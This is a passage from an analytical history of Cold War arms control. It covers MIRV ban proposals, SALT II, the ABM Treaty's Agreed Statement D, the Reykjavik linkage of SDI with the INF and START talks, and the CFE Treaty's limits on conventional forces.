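American officials had considered banning MIRVs. In January 1967, before the talks began, State Department officials proposed a ban on testing any new strategic weapons, which would have covered MIRVs. Gerard Smith revived the idea in 1969 with a plan called "Stop Where We Are", under which both countries would freeze their launchers and give up MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that an agreement that limited only some weapons would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Two of Kissinger's aides came to support the plan, as did the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, for a time. The Joint Chiefs opposed it, arguing that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon forbade Smith to propose it to the Soviets.

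Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, and neither side could rely on MIRVs it had not tested. Once a country had finished its tests, however, only inspectors on the ground could tell whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several, so any ban on testing had to come early. The United States had flown seven MIRV tests on its Minuteman missile by June 1969, planned 21 more over the following year, and finished testing in the summer of 1970.

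Many people with access to secret information thought a MIRV ban could work. The Joint Chiefs had said since 1967 that it would need on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union was certain to refuse, but there was already evidence that satellites could monitor a ban on flight tests. John McCloy, who chaired a government advisory committee on arms control, told Nixon that American intelligence could safely check a MIRV ban without inspectors. Several physicists who advised Kissinger agreed.

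Under pressure from Congress, the White House offered a ban on MIRVs in April 1970. The offer prohibited testing and deployment but not production, and it required on-site inspections. This would have let the United States, which had nearly finished testing, keep making MIRVs while the Soviet Union could not develop them. The Soviet counter-offer required no inspections and prohibited production and deployment but not testing, which would have let Moscow catch up. Kieninger concludes that Kissinger designed the American offer to fail. McCloy complained to Nixon at the time that critics could fairly call the offer unreasonable.

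In Krepon's judgement, freedom of action was the decisive motive and verification was secondary. Nixon told his military chiefs in 1971 that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves". Laird later explained that MIRVs were a relatively cheap way to modernise the missile force when many members of Congress opposed defence spending. MIRVs also meant that more warheads would survive a Soviet first strike. That argument had some merit while the Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year.

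Officials used the connection between offence and defence to protect MIRVs, since a complete ban on missile defences would have removed a main argument for MIRVs. In July 1970 the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, wrote to Kissinger that the MIRV programme would be easier to defend before Congress if the Soviets kept a defence around their capital. When the Soviet negotiator explored a complete ban on defences in July 1971, Smith wanted to propose one at once, but Nixon stopped him.

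Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a real MIRV ban. Its delegation did not raise the subject in the first round of talks, and in 1969 the CIA had already seen signs of a Soviet MIRV programme. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's closest colleagues, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the talks, but he doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept both a ban and sharp limits on defences, and then won Soviet agreement as well. Joint control was technically possible, but neither government is known to have wanted it enough. The officials who refused to ban MIRVs understood well how the technologies interacted, so separate negotiating tracks did not cause the omission.

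### What SALT II tried to repair

By 1973 Kissinger was trying to limit MIRVs, which he had previously protected. In March he warned a colleague that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "a first strike world again". In May he proposed to Brezhnev that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on its land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger admitted in private that the cynicism of the American position embarrassed him. In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs.

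It took nearly five more years to turn this into a treaty, partly because new weapons had arrived. The two sides could not agree on whether the Soviet Backfire bomber was a strategic weapon or how to count American cruise missiles, which are small, pilotless and able to fly low enough to evade radar.

The SALT II treaty, signed in June 1979, was to lower the overall ceiling from 2,400 to 2,250 (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). Within that ceiling, each side could have at most 1,320 missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles combined. At most 1,200 of these could be missiles with MIRVs, and at most 820 of those could be land-based. For the first time, the two countries limited warheads per missile. Existing types of ICBM could carry no more warheads than had already been tested on them, and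 the one new type allowed to each side could carry no more than ten.

It was hard to tell which missiles in silos had MIRVs, so the drafters also adopted a counting rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever it carried. Satellites could then count the launchers, and flight tests showed which types to include. The rule was workable in 1979 and would have been easier to apply ten years earlier, when almost no missiles had MIRVs.

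The ceilings were still high. If all 820 land-based missiles had carried ten warheads each, they would have held 8,200, more than twice Haig's figure for the entire Soviet missile force in 1972. The Pentagon's history criticises the SALT limits in general as ceilings that left room to grow and did not stop modernisation. SALT II also never entered into force. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the Senate never held one.

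### Agreed Statement D and defences not yet invented

The ABM Treaty was more ambitious than the Interim Agreement in that its negotiators tried to cover technology that did not yet exist. In 1971 all missile defences used radars to track warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them. Lasers might one day replace both. Smith warned his Soviet counterpart that if the treaty limited only existing equipment, they might think they had limited missile defences when they had limited only launchers, interceptors and radars.

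The American side had to settle its position first. One member of Smith's delegation, J. Graham Parsons, conceded that laser weapons sounded like "Buck Rogers", the science fiction hero, but sympathised with Pentagon officials who thought it unwise to block them. The Joint Chiefs opposed restrictions, and Kissinger wanted to put off the question because such systems would not matter until the 1980s. In August 1971 Nixon nevertheless told the delegation to seek a ban on deploying any defence that used devices other than radars, interceptors and launchers. He also wanted a ban on developing or testing defences based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers. The administration was interested in fixed, land-based lasers, so research on them was to remain legal. Nixon ordered his negotiators not to discuss future systems in detail in case they revealed that interest.

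The Soviet delegation objected to restricting new technology, saying that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown". Aleksandr Shchukin, a member of the delegation, asked why the two sides should forbid new components that did the same job better and more cheaply. The negotiators compromised in two steps. In December 1971 they agreed to define a missile defence by its function, as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The American diplomat Raymond Garthoff proposed the word "currently" so that the definition would also cover later components. In early 1972 the negotiators moved the rule on new technology out of the treaty and into an interpretive statement, which they initialled with the treaty.

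Agreed Statement D, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972), deals with defences "based on other physical principles" whose components could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars. If anyone created such a defence, the parties would discuss specific limits on it in their joint commission and agree on them by amending the treaty. The stated purpose was to uphold the ban on deploying defences outside the permitted sites. In practice, neither country could deploy a new kind of defence unless the other consented.

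The drafters defined the forbidden function and left the details to a later negotiation, in which a country that wanted a new defence would need the other's agreement. They therefore did not have to predict which technology would succeed. This suits fast-changing technology better than a list of equipment would. The weakness was that the statement covered deployment clearly but left testing to the treaty's other articles.

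In the mid-1980s, lawyers in the Reagan administration reinterpreted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow tests of the space-based defences that the president wanted. On their reading, the treaty's ban on developing and testing space-based systems applied only to the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. Newer kinds fell under Agreed Statement D alone, which restricted deployment but not testing. On the traditional reading, the ban on space-based systems covered every technology, and Statement D dealt with new kinds of fixed, land-based defence.

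The negotiating record favours the traditional reading. Nixon's instructions asked for a ban on developing and testing space-based defences of any kind, and Garthoff's word "currently" makes little sense if the definition covered only equipment from 1972. In January 1972 a Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, said that his side had accepted the American position "entirely", apart from its place outside the treaty's main text. But the Soviets' earlier resistance and Nixon's order to avoid detailed discussion left room for lawyers to dispute the traditional reading. Burr reports that the permissive reading was official policy under Reagan and the first President Bush, although participants in the original talks sharply criticised it. The Clinton administration restored the traditional reading.

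### The American withdrawal

In the nearly thirty years the treaty lasted, neither country built a nationwide missile defence. At the first five-yearly review, in 1977, both agreed that the treaty was working and needed no amendment. President George W. Bush ended it because he and his advisers expected long-range missile threats from Iraq and North Korea, which the treaty did not bind, and regarded it as a relic of the Cold War.

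Unlike Reagan's lawyers, Bush's officials openly said that their plans would break the treaty. The plans included interceptor silos at Fort Greely in Alaska, far from either permitted area, tests using radars not designed for missile defence, and research on a space-based laser. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, still saw the treaty as a source of stability, and Russian officials worried that an American defence could weaken their deterrent. In 2001 the two governments discussed combining cuts in nuclear forces with more freedom to test defences, but they did not agree on changes to the treaty.

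In December 2001 Bush gave the six months' notice the ABM Treaty required, and the United States withdrew from it on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles.

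## The 1985 to 1991 talks on nuclear and space weapons: a package that had to be untied

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a non-nuclear shield against a full-scale Soviet attack. Its supporters imagined thousands of sensors and interceptors on land, at sea, in the air and in space, which the ABM Treaty did not allow. For most of the decade the Soviet Union refused to halve its long-range nuclear weapons unless the United States accepted tight limits on SDI. A similar link between missiles and defences had helped to produce two agreements in 1972, but in the 1980s it delayed agreements that the two governments were otherwise close to reaching, and Moscow dropped the link in stages.

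### One negotiation or three

The Nuclear and Space Talks opened in Geneva on 12 March 1985, with separate teams for three subjects. The first was strategic weapons, the long-range missiles and bombers that the two countries aimed at each other. The second was medium-range missiles, which mainly threatened Europe and Asia. The third was defence and space, which in practice meant SDI.

A dispute over medium-range missiles had already ended one negotiation. In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. When American Pershing II and cruise missiles arrived in Western Europe in late 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out. Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II most because it could reach Soviet territory quickly. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, called it "a gun pressed to our temple".

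Even before the talks began, the two governments disagreed about how the three subjects fitted together. In January 1985 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the American secretary of state, George Shultz, issued a joint statement promising that all the questions would be "considered and resolved in their interrelationship" (quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). The Los Angeles Times (1985) pointed out how closely these words followed Gromyko's own on arriving in Geneva. But according to an American record of the meeting, held by the Reagan Library, Gromyko wanted no agreement on one subject to become final until all three were ready, though he allowed some exceptions. Shultz accepted that the subjects were related but wanted to seek an agreement on each one separately.

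Moscow had the same strategic reason for the link as in the invented example. Every cut in the Soviet arsenal would leave fewer missiles to survive a first strike and get past a shield. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* explains that Reagan's officials also saw offence and defence as connected, but concluded that if both countries had shields that could stop nearly everything, neither would gain by striking first and both could safely give up their missiles. Reagan offered to share the technology. Gorbachev wanted to halt SDI before disarming, while Reagan wanted SDI as insurance for a disarmed world. A joint limit needs some shared view of what the weapons do in combination, which the two governments lacked.

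Medium-range missiles had much less to do with SDI. The Pershing II could have taken part in a first strike, but the SS-20 could not reach most of the United States, and the Soviet Union kept it in the package mainly for leverage. The National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) contains the minutes of a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, at which a colleague asked Gorbachev what the Soviet Union would lose by taking the SS-20 out of the package. He answered, "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI."

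### Reykjavik

Moscow changed its position several times on whether to link medium-range missiles to the other issues in the talks. Maynard Glitman, who negotiated on the missiles for the United States, described the changes in an interview published by ADST, an oral history project for American diplomats. The Soviet side began by linking everything, but Gorbachev separated the medium-range missiles during a visit to Paris in 1985. In January 1986 one of his deputy foreign ministers announced that an agreement on them depended on SDI after all. A month later Gorbachev used a visit by Senator Edward Kennedy to suggest that a separate treaty was possible, and that remained the Soviet position until October.

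In January 1986 the Soviet Union proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. In the first stage the superpowers would halve their strategic weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe, on condition that they banned space weapons and kept strictly to the ABM Treaty. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the plan to the Soviet General Staff, whose drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. Reagan took it more seriously than most of his officials, but his reply in February dealt only with the medium-range missiles, the part that the United States could accept without limiting SDI.

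Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. The Americans expected a working meeting to prepare for a later summit, but Gorbachev arrived with large concessions, which Blanton and Savranskaya list in *Reykjavik*. He offered to halve strategic weapons, including the heavy missiles in which the Soviet Union had a huge lead. He no longer asked that British and French nuclear forces count in the medium-range balance. He would permit research on SDI as long as testing stayed in the laboratory.

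On the second morning the leaders settled the main terms for medium-range missiles. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session records that they agreed to allow none in Europe, 100 warheads on Soviet missiles in Asia and 100 on American missiles in the United States. They had also agreed in principle to halve strategic weapons. Gorbachev then said that his proposals were a package, and Reagan replied that they should not be linked.

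By the afternoon the American side had its own package. Both countries would commit to staying in the ABM Treaty for ten years, halving their strategic weapons in the first five and eliminating all ballistic missiles in the second five. After that, either could deploy defences. Gorbachev's text also had a ten-year commitment and deep cuts, but it abolished strategic weapons of every kind and left defences after the ten years to negotiation. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for this final session records both leaders saying they would be willing to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

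They could not agree about testing. The American text allowed whatever research, development and testing the ABM Treaty permitted, and Reagan's lawyers read the treaty as permitting tests in space. Gorbachev insisted on the word "laboratory". Reagan offered to leave the question to a later meeting in Washington, but Gorbachev said there was no package without that word. Reagan then asked for the concession as a personal favour. Gorbachev answered that he would sign in two minutes if they banned tests in space, but that he could not return to Moscow if he allowed them. The meeting ended without agreement, even on the medium-range missiles.

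### How adding a subject makes or breaks a deal

Economists had already worked out why negotiators tie subjects together. In *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979), Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett considered deals that would benefit two countries overall but give most of the benefit to one. Governments can rarely even out the gains with cash, but they can add a second deal that favours the other country. James Sebenius, who studies negotiation, pointed out in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that negotiators choose which subjects to include, and that adding or removing one can create or destroy a deal.

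Linking subjects can make a deal possible or block one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a cut in one weapon is a gain of 3 for country A and a loss of 1 for country B, while a cut in another is a loss of 1 for A and a gain of 3 for B. B would refuse the first cut on its own and A would refuse the second, but each gains 2 if they sign both. Then B adds a third subject, which is a loss of 5 for A and a gain of 4 for B. B would now gain 6 from the whole package, but A would lose 3, so A refuses all of it, including the trade that both wanted.

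At Reykjavik the two sides' main aims were roughly these:

| Subject | What Reagan wanted most | What Gorbachev wanted most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic weapons | Deep cuts, then no ballistic missiles | Deep cuts, then no strategic weapons at all | Agreement in principle to halve them |
| Medium-range missiles | Removal of the SS-20, in Asia as well as Europe | Removal of the Pershing II from Europe | None in Europe, 100 warheads each elsewhere |
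| Space and defence | Freedom to test SDI and later deploy it | Tests of space weapons only in the laboratory for ten years | No agreement |

The trades that Tollison and Willett described work best when each side cares most about a different subject. At Reykjavik both leaders cared most about SDI and wanted opposite things from it. Gorbachev offered about the largest cuts in nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union could make, and Reagan still would not accept limits on SDI. Including medium-range missiles in the same package could not change that, and it delayed a deal on them.

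Removing SDI from the agenda would probably have allowed an agreement only on medium-range missiles. As long as Gorbachev believed that a shield could threaten a smaller Soviet arsenal, halving that arsenal without limits on the shield could look worse to him than doing nothing. He had less reason to believe this than his position at Reykjavik suggested. According to Blanton and Savranskaya, Soviet scientists had told him that SDI would probably not work, and that decoys and extra launchers would defeat it cheaply. In March 1986 he had already told the Politburo to stop being afraid of SDI.

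The gap between the two sides also shifted after the summit. On 30 October, less than three weeks later, Gorbachev told the Politburo that he would accept tests in the air and on the ground, but not in space. When the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took this position to Vienna in early November, the Americans declined to discuss it. By then Washington was retreating from what Reagan had offered, because the armed forces and several allies objected to giving up ballistic missiles, let alone all nuclear weapons.

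### Separating the medium-range missiles

In the days after Reykjavik, Soviet officials contradicted one another in public. The chief Soviet negotiator said in London that a separate agreement on medium-range missiles might be possible. Two days later, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman ruled it out, saying "we cannot divide this package", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Bars Separate Euromissile Pact*. Reagan complained in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the package was meant to kill SDI.

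Pressure to untie the package came from several directions in early 1987. Henry Kissinger and other prominent Americans visited Moscow in February, and members of the group told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, that the package made further progress impossible. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, called for quick progress at a Moscow conference, even if that meant a separate treaty. On 25 February Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a long memorandum, which the National Security Archive (2019) describes as the strongest single argument for untying the package.

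Yakovlev argued that Reagan had less than two years left in office, that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened him, and that only a major new offer would persuade his administration to negotiate seriously. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, which would hurt its image in Europe, and a popular announcement would help make up for that. These arguments had little to do with SDI or Soviet security. The Politburo met the next day. Shevardnadze wanted something to offset the tests, and Gromyko, by then no longer foreign minister, suggested taking the SS-20 out of the package, though he called this a step backwards. On 28 February Gorbachev publicly proposed to take the problem of medium-range missiles in Europe "out of the block of issues" and conclude a separate agreement.

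The negotiators then went further on this one subject than the leaders had at Reykjavik. The Reykjavik terms left 100 warheads on each side and only froze the number of shorter-range missiles, which can travel between 500 and 1,000 kilometres. NATO governments worried that the Soviet Union could use these to get around a limit on longer-range missiles, a form of displacement. Soviet officials had a similar worry about West Germany's Pershing I missiles. Kieninger reports that the planned replacement, with a range just under 1,000 kilometres, could be converted within 48 hours into a Pershing II, with a range of 1,800 kilometres. By July 1987 Gorbachev had accepted a worldwide ban on both ranges, and in August West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Kohl, agreed to give up the German missiles. The separate treaty therefore limited two neighbouring classes of weapon together, to stop one from replacing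 the other.

A complete ban was also easier to verify than a low limit. Glitman explained that if each side could keep 100 missiles, inspectors who saw a missile would have to establish that it was not the 101st. Under a ban, a single missile would prove a violation. The Soviet Union, which had long resisted inspections, now offered more intrusive ones than the United States was ready to accept.

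Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, less than fourteen months after Reykjavik. It banned the two countries' land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them:

| | Intermediate range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
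| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |

The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. They included 239 of a new missile, the Oka, which Soviet officials said had a range of only 400 kilometres, too short for the treaty to have to cover it. Gorbachev conceded the Oka to Shultz at a meeting in April 1987, having kept Akhromeyev away until the discussion moved on to strategic weapons. Savranskaya and Blanton describe this as the start of the first real break between Gorbachev and the military leadership.

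### START I without limits on defences

In December 1987 Reagan suggested that the Soviets had also dropped their demand for limits on SDI. Shultz disagreed, telling reporters in Brussels that he did not sense "any particular delinkage" between SDI and strategic weapons (The Harvard Crimson, 1987). He was right, as the Soviet negotiators showed in January 1988 when they proposed a protocol to the planned Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) that would have banned the deployment of SDI for ten years. If either country had broken the protocol or the ABM Treaty, START would have lapsed. The Americans answered with separate drafts on strategic weapons and defences, and refused to link them.

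According to the Congressional Research Service, the Soviet Union then retreated in stages. It first agreed that there could be two documents but insisted on finishing them together. In September 1989 it agreed to conclude START without an agreement on defences, while asking for a joint statement that it could leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. In February 1990 it dropped that request too. When Gorbachev and the first President Bush signed START I in July 1991, the Soviet government issued its own statement that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for leaving START. The United States issued a statement denying this.

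START I limited each country to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, as the treaty counted them. It set no limits on missile defences.

The link with defences explains only part of the nearly five years between Reykjavik and the signing. By September 1989 Moscow had stopped making the treaty depend on an agreement on defences, but the two governments still needed almost two more years to finish it. They also disagreed about how many of the allowed warheads each country could put on each type of missile or bomber. Blanton and Savranskaya attribute much of the delay to the American armed forces, which objected to on-site inspections long after the Soviets had accepted them.

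### Who gained from the package

Kieninger gives Shultz much of the credit for the INF Treaty, partly because he abandoned linkage, mostly meaning the older practice, associated with Kissinger, of making arms talks depend on Soviet conduct elsewhere, such as in Afghanistan. Shultz's refusal to do that kept the negotiations going. In April 1987 he went to Moscow although seventy senators and the defence secretary wanted him to stay at home because of Soviet spying on the American embassy there. His rejection of linkage does not show that he untied the weapons package. He hoped as early as November 1985 to succeed in "breaking INF out for special treatment", and the United States consistently asked for separate agreements. But the Politburo decided to untie the package, persuaded by arguments about Reagan's remaining time in office and European opinion. An essay in War on the Rocks spreads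 the credit for the treaty more widely, to Reagan's ambition, Gorbachev's wish to cut or eliminate nuclear weapons, and the American adviser Paul Nitze's skill in handling the Washington bureaucracy.

Separate agreements also suited the United States because SDI, the programme the Soviet Union wanted to limit, was American. SDI went ahead whenever negotiators left it out of an agreement. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Washington put protecting missile defence above completing a treaty on offensive weapons, while Moscow in the end chose the treaty. Untying the package was a Soviet concession, and Soviet officers saw it as one at the time.

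Savranskaya and Blanton's account makes the package look more useful. At Reykjavik, the Soviet defence ministry accepted the removal of medium-range missiles only as part of a compromise that also limited SDI. Gorbachev later gave up the limits on SDI but kept the rest, so the INF Treaty removed the missiles without the limits the ministry had accepted in return. If the package did produce lasting concessions, nearly all of them were Soviet. The American offer to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years had shrunk to seven by the spring of 1987.

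The dates weaken this argument somewhat. A Soviet general suggested leaving out British and French forces when he met Glitman in August 1986, and Gorbachev repeated the suggestion in a letter to Reagan in September. Both came before Reykjavik, while a separate treaty was still on offer. The concessions on the Oka and on the last SS-20s in Asia came after the package was untied. The package partly explains why the military accepted the Reykjavik terms, but most of what made the INF Treaty so far-reaching came from negotiating on missiles alone.

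The package held up the Reykjavik terms on medium-range missiles for only four and a half months, until Gorbachev released them. Much of 1987 was spent on matters the package had not settled, such as shorter-range missiles and inspections. The case is still strong evidence against joint control, because the two sides had terms for one subject and could not sign them. It is weaker evidence against linking strategic weapons to defences, because that connection was real and the Soviet Union had a reason to hesitate, whereas the link between SDI and the SS-20 was mostly for bargaining.

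Offence and defence remained connected, but neither the senators nor the officials who testified at the Senate's 1992 hearings on START I mentioned the Soviet statement about the ABM Treaty. When the United States left that treaty in 2002, Russia did not carry out the Soviet threat to leave START I, and it concluded another treaty with the United States that further reduced strategic weapons. Postponing the question therefore did little harm to arms control between the two countries for more than a decade, though it also left the United States free to build defences.

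The same dispute arose again in 2010, when the United States and Russia signed New START, the successor to START I. Its preamble recognised that offensive and defensive weapons were related and that this relationship would become more important as nuclear arsenals shrank. Russia said the treaty could last only if the United States did not expand its missile defences. The United States replied that it intended to keep improving them, and limits on missile defence have remained among Russia's demands.

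## The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe: five kinds of weapon limited for one effect

While the two superpowers argued over missile shields, members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact were negotiating in Vienna over their non-nuclear forces in Europe. On 19 November 1990, NATO's 16 members and the Pact's six remaining members signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). Its preamble, as printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), makes it a high priority to eliminate "the capability for launching surprise attack and for initiating large-scale offensive action" in Europe.

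The CFE Treaty is the fullest working example of an effects-based limit. Its drafters identified the equipment a large attack needs and capped it. They could not simply forbid the ability to attack, as the ABM Treaty had forbidden a nationwide missile defence, because an army defends itself with much the same equipment. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *How to control?* points out that most weapons serve both purposes.

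### Why five kinds of weapon

Tanks can break through a defended line, but alone they are vulnerable to soldiers with anti-tank weapons, so infantry travel with them in armoured vehicles. Artillery pins down the defenders, while aircraft and attack helicopters strike the reserves coming up to close the gap. Each weapon makes the others more effective, so their effects multiply. The treaty limits all five, and its definition of artillery refers to the support that guns give to "combined arms formations".

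Besides weapons, the treaty limited armoured bridge-layers, vehicles that carry and place a bridge. Each alliance could keep no more than 740 of them in active units. An armoured column that has to wait for engineers at every river loses much of the benefit of surprise.

The drafters tried to stop countries from getting around a limit on one category of weapon by building up another. A light vehicle with a tank-sized gun did not count as a tank, but it did count as an armoured combat vehicle, and each alliance could have only 1,500 such vehicles. If a country gave its internal security forces more than 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles, the excess counted against its limits.

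### Ceilings, zones and inspections

Both alliances received the same ceilings for the area between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains:

| | Each alliance | Of which in active units | Any one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | – | 5,150 |
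| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | – | 1,500 |

The treaty set equal ceilings for the two alliances, so the Soviet Union, which had far more equipment, had to make larger cuts. The treaty also limited each country to about a third of the two alliances' combined total, which in practice affected only the Soviet Union, according to the State Department report in the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* to the Senate (1991).

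Limits on total numbers do not prevent a surprise attack if one side can quietly gather its forces at one point. The treaty therefore divided the area into zones, nested around the centre of the continent. In the innermost zone, made up of Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Low Countries, each alliance could have 7,500 tanks in active units. A separate limit of 4,700 tanks applied to the northern and southern flanks, so that forces moved out of the centre would not build up there. Aircraft and helicopters, which can cross a zone in hours, had no zonal limits.

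Ground equipment above the active-unit limits had to go into storage sites with a fence at least 1.5 metres high and no more than three gates. Except for small numbers removed for maintenance, a country had to give 42 days' notice before taking anything out, and each alliance could have at most 550 stored tanks out at a time. These rules did more to preserve warning of an attack than to reduce the amount of equipment.

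Every year the parties exchanged data on how much equipment they had, where it was and which units held it. Inspectors could then check between 10 and 20 per cent of those units and sites, depending on the period. They named the place to be inspected only after entering the country. They could also ask to inspect undeclared areas, although the host could refuse if it gave reasonable assurances. The host could also keep them out of buildings with doors less than two metres wide, since no tank would fit through.

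The treaty's limits served a joint purpose, but each category had a separate cap. A country could not give up tanks in return for more aircraft, whereas the 1930 naval treaty had let its parties exchange heavy cruisers for light ones. The parties treated the weapons jointly by choosing the five categories and setting their limits in one negotiation.

### What the parties destroyed

The parties had 40 months after the treaty took effect in 1992 to remove the surplus, mostly by cutting up, crushing or blowing up the equipment. They eliminated about 52,000 pieces inside the treaty area, or 69,000 including voluntary cuts, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Major instruments of European conventional arms control*. Equipment east of the Urals accounts for most of the difference.

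An official American history published by the Federation of American Scientists gives national holdings in all five categories combined:

| | July 1992 | November 1995 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12,846 | 4,718 | 63% |
| Germany | 22,300 | 8,599 | 61% |
| Russia | 42,692 | 25,356 | 41% |
| Ukraine | 18,341 | 13,950 | 24% |
| France | 8,219 | 7,080 | 14% |

According to the same history, the treaty does not deserve all the credit for this. The United States had moved forces from Europe to the Gulf War and was shrinking its army anyway, Russia was short of money, and Germany had inherited the East German arsenal. Many states cut their forces well below the treaty's limits. NATO later counted fewer than 25,000 tanks in the treaty area, against a combined limit of 40,000.

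Because the ceilings were so loose, the inspections probably mattered more than the limits themselves. The parties carried out more than 4,000 inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*. These let each government see that its neighbours were disarming, even as new armies formed after the breakup of the Soviet Union.

### Sixteen years of talks on troop numbers

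The two alliances had already tried to limit their armies in Central Europe. The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks opened in Vienna in 1973 and closed in February 1989 without agreement (Hansard, 1989). The Soviet side had objected even to the word "balanced", which implied that the larger force should make the larger cut.

NATO wanted both alliances to reduce to a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops in the region. The Warsaw Pact preferred equal or proportional cuts, which would have preserved its lead. Bluth, who studied Warsaw Pact archives, found that the Pact wanted to protect its advantages while constraining the West German army.

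The sides also disagreed on how many soldiers there were. In 1976 the Warsaw Pact declared that it had 815,000 ground troops in the region, while NATO estimated that it had 956,000. The difference of 141,000 was about twice the number of Soviet troops that NATO had proposed to send home in the first phase, so even a signed agreement would have left the West unsure whether the cuts had happened.

Critics also blamed the decision to count manpower instead of tanks or aircraft. The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms*, an advocacy paper written while the talks were under way, objected that tanks and aircraft were more destabilising. That is a fair criticism of the main proposals, though NATO's opening offer had also asked the Soviet Union to withdraw 1,700 tanks. Freedman's *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions* attributes the failure to governments having started the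 talks for political purposes, without a clear basis for agreement.

By 1989 the politics had changed. Oleg Grinevsky, who later led the Soviet CFE team, recalled that Gorbachev told his negotiators in December 1985 that he wanted "real reductions" (Federation of American Scientists, *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*). The INF Treaty of 1987 had made inspections on Soviet soil acceptable, and in December 1988 Gorbachev announced that 50,000 troops would leave Eastern Europe unilaterally. The Warsaw Pact published its force figures on 30 January 1989. They still differed from NATO's, but an American official said they were "in the right ballpark" (Los Angeles Times, *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*).

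Bluth found that Soviet generals thought the balance was shifting towards the West in the 1980s, which gave them their own reasons to consider limits. Formal negotiations began in March 1989 and took 20 months. During that time communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and several Warsaw Pact members became as eager as NATO to see Soviet forces leave.

Most of the credit therefore belongs to politics, but the treaty's design seems to have helped. The CFE negotiators also discussed troop limits, under the same favourable conditions, but put them off to later talks. Those talks produced a separate political agreement in 1992 under which each state chose its own ceiling. Russia's was 1,450,000, and it declared 818,471 troops in 1995. The American ceiling was more than double the number of troops actually present. These limits required little of states, whereas the equipment limits, which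 were ready first, required them to destroy weapons.

### Weapons invented after 1990

A long annex lists the models of tank, gun and aircraft that counted in 1990, but the treaty's limits also applied to future weapons in the five categories. Each definition of a tank or gun begins with what the weapon does and then adds technical details such as weight and calibre. According to the State Department's analysis, the general description takes precedence over these details. If a country built a vehicle that did a tank's job with a smaller but better gun, the parties could agree to count it as a tank.

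The parties could update the list of models only by consensus in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee, so a single objection could block a change. They last updated it in 1997.

The treaty's definitions cover armed drones because the negotiators expected uncrewed vehicles and did not mention a crew. A combat aircraft is a fixed-wing or swing-wing aircraft equipped to attack targets with missiles, bombs, guns or "other weapons of destruction", so a large drone that fires missiles counts as one. The definition sets no minimum size. Read literally, even a hand-launched drone that drops a small bomb counts toward an alliance's limit of 6,800 combat aircraft, and a country at its own limit would have to scrap a jet to buy one.

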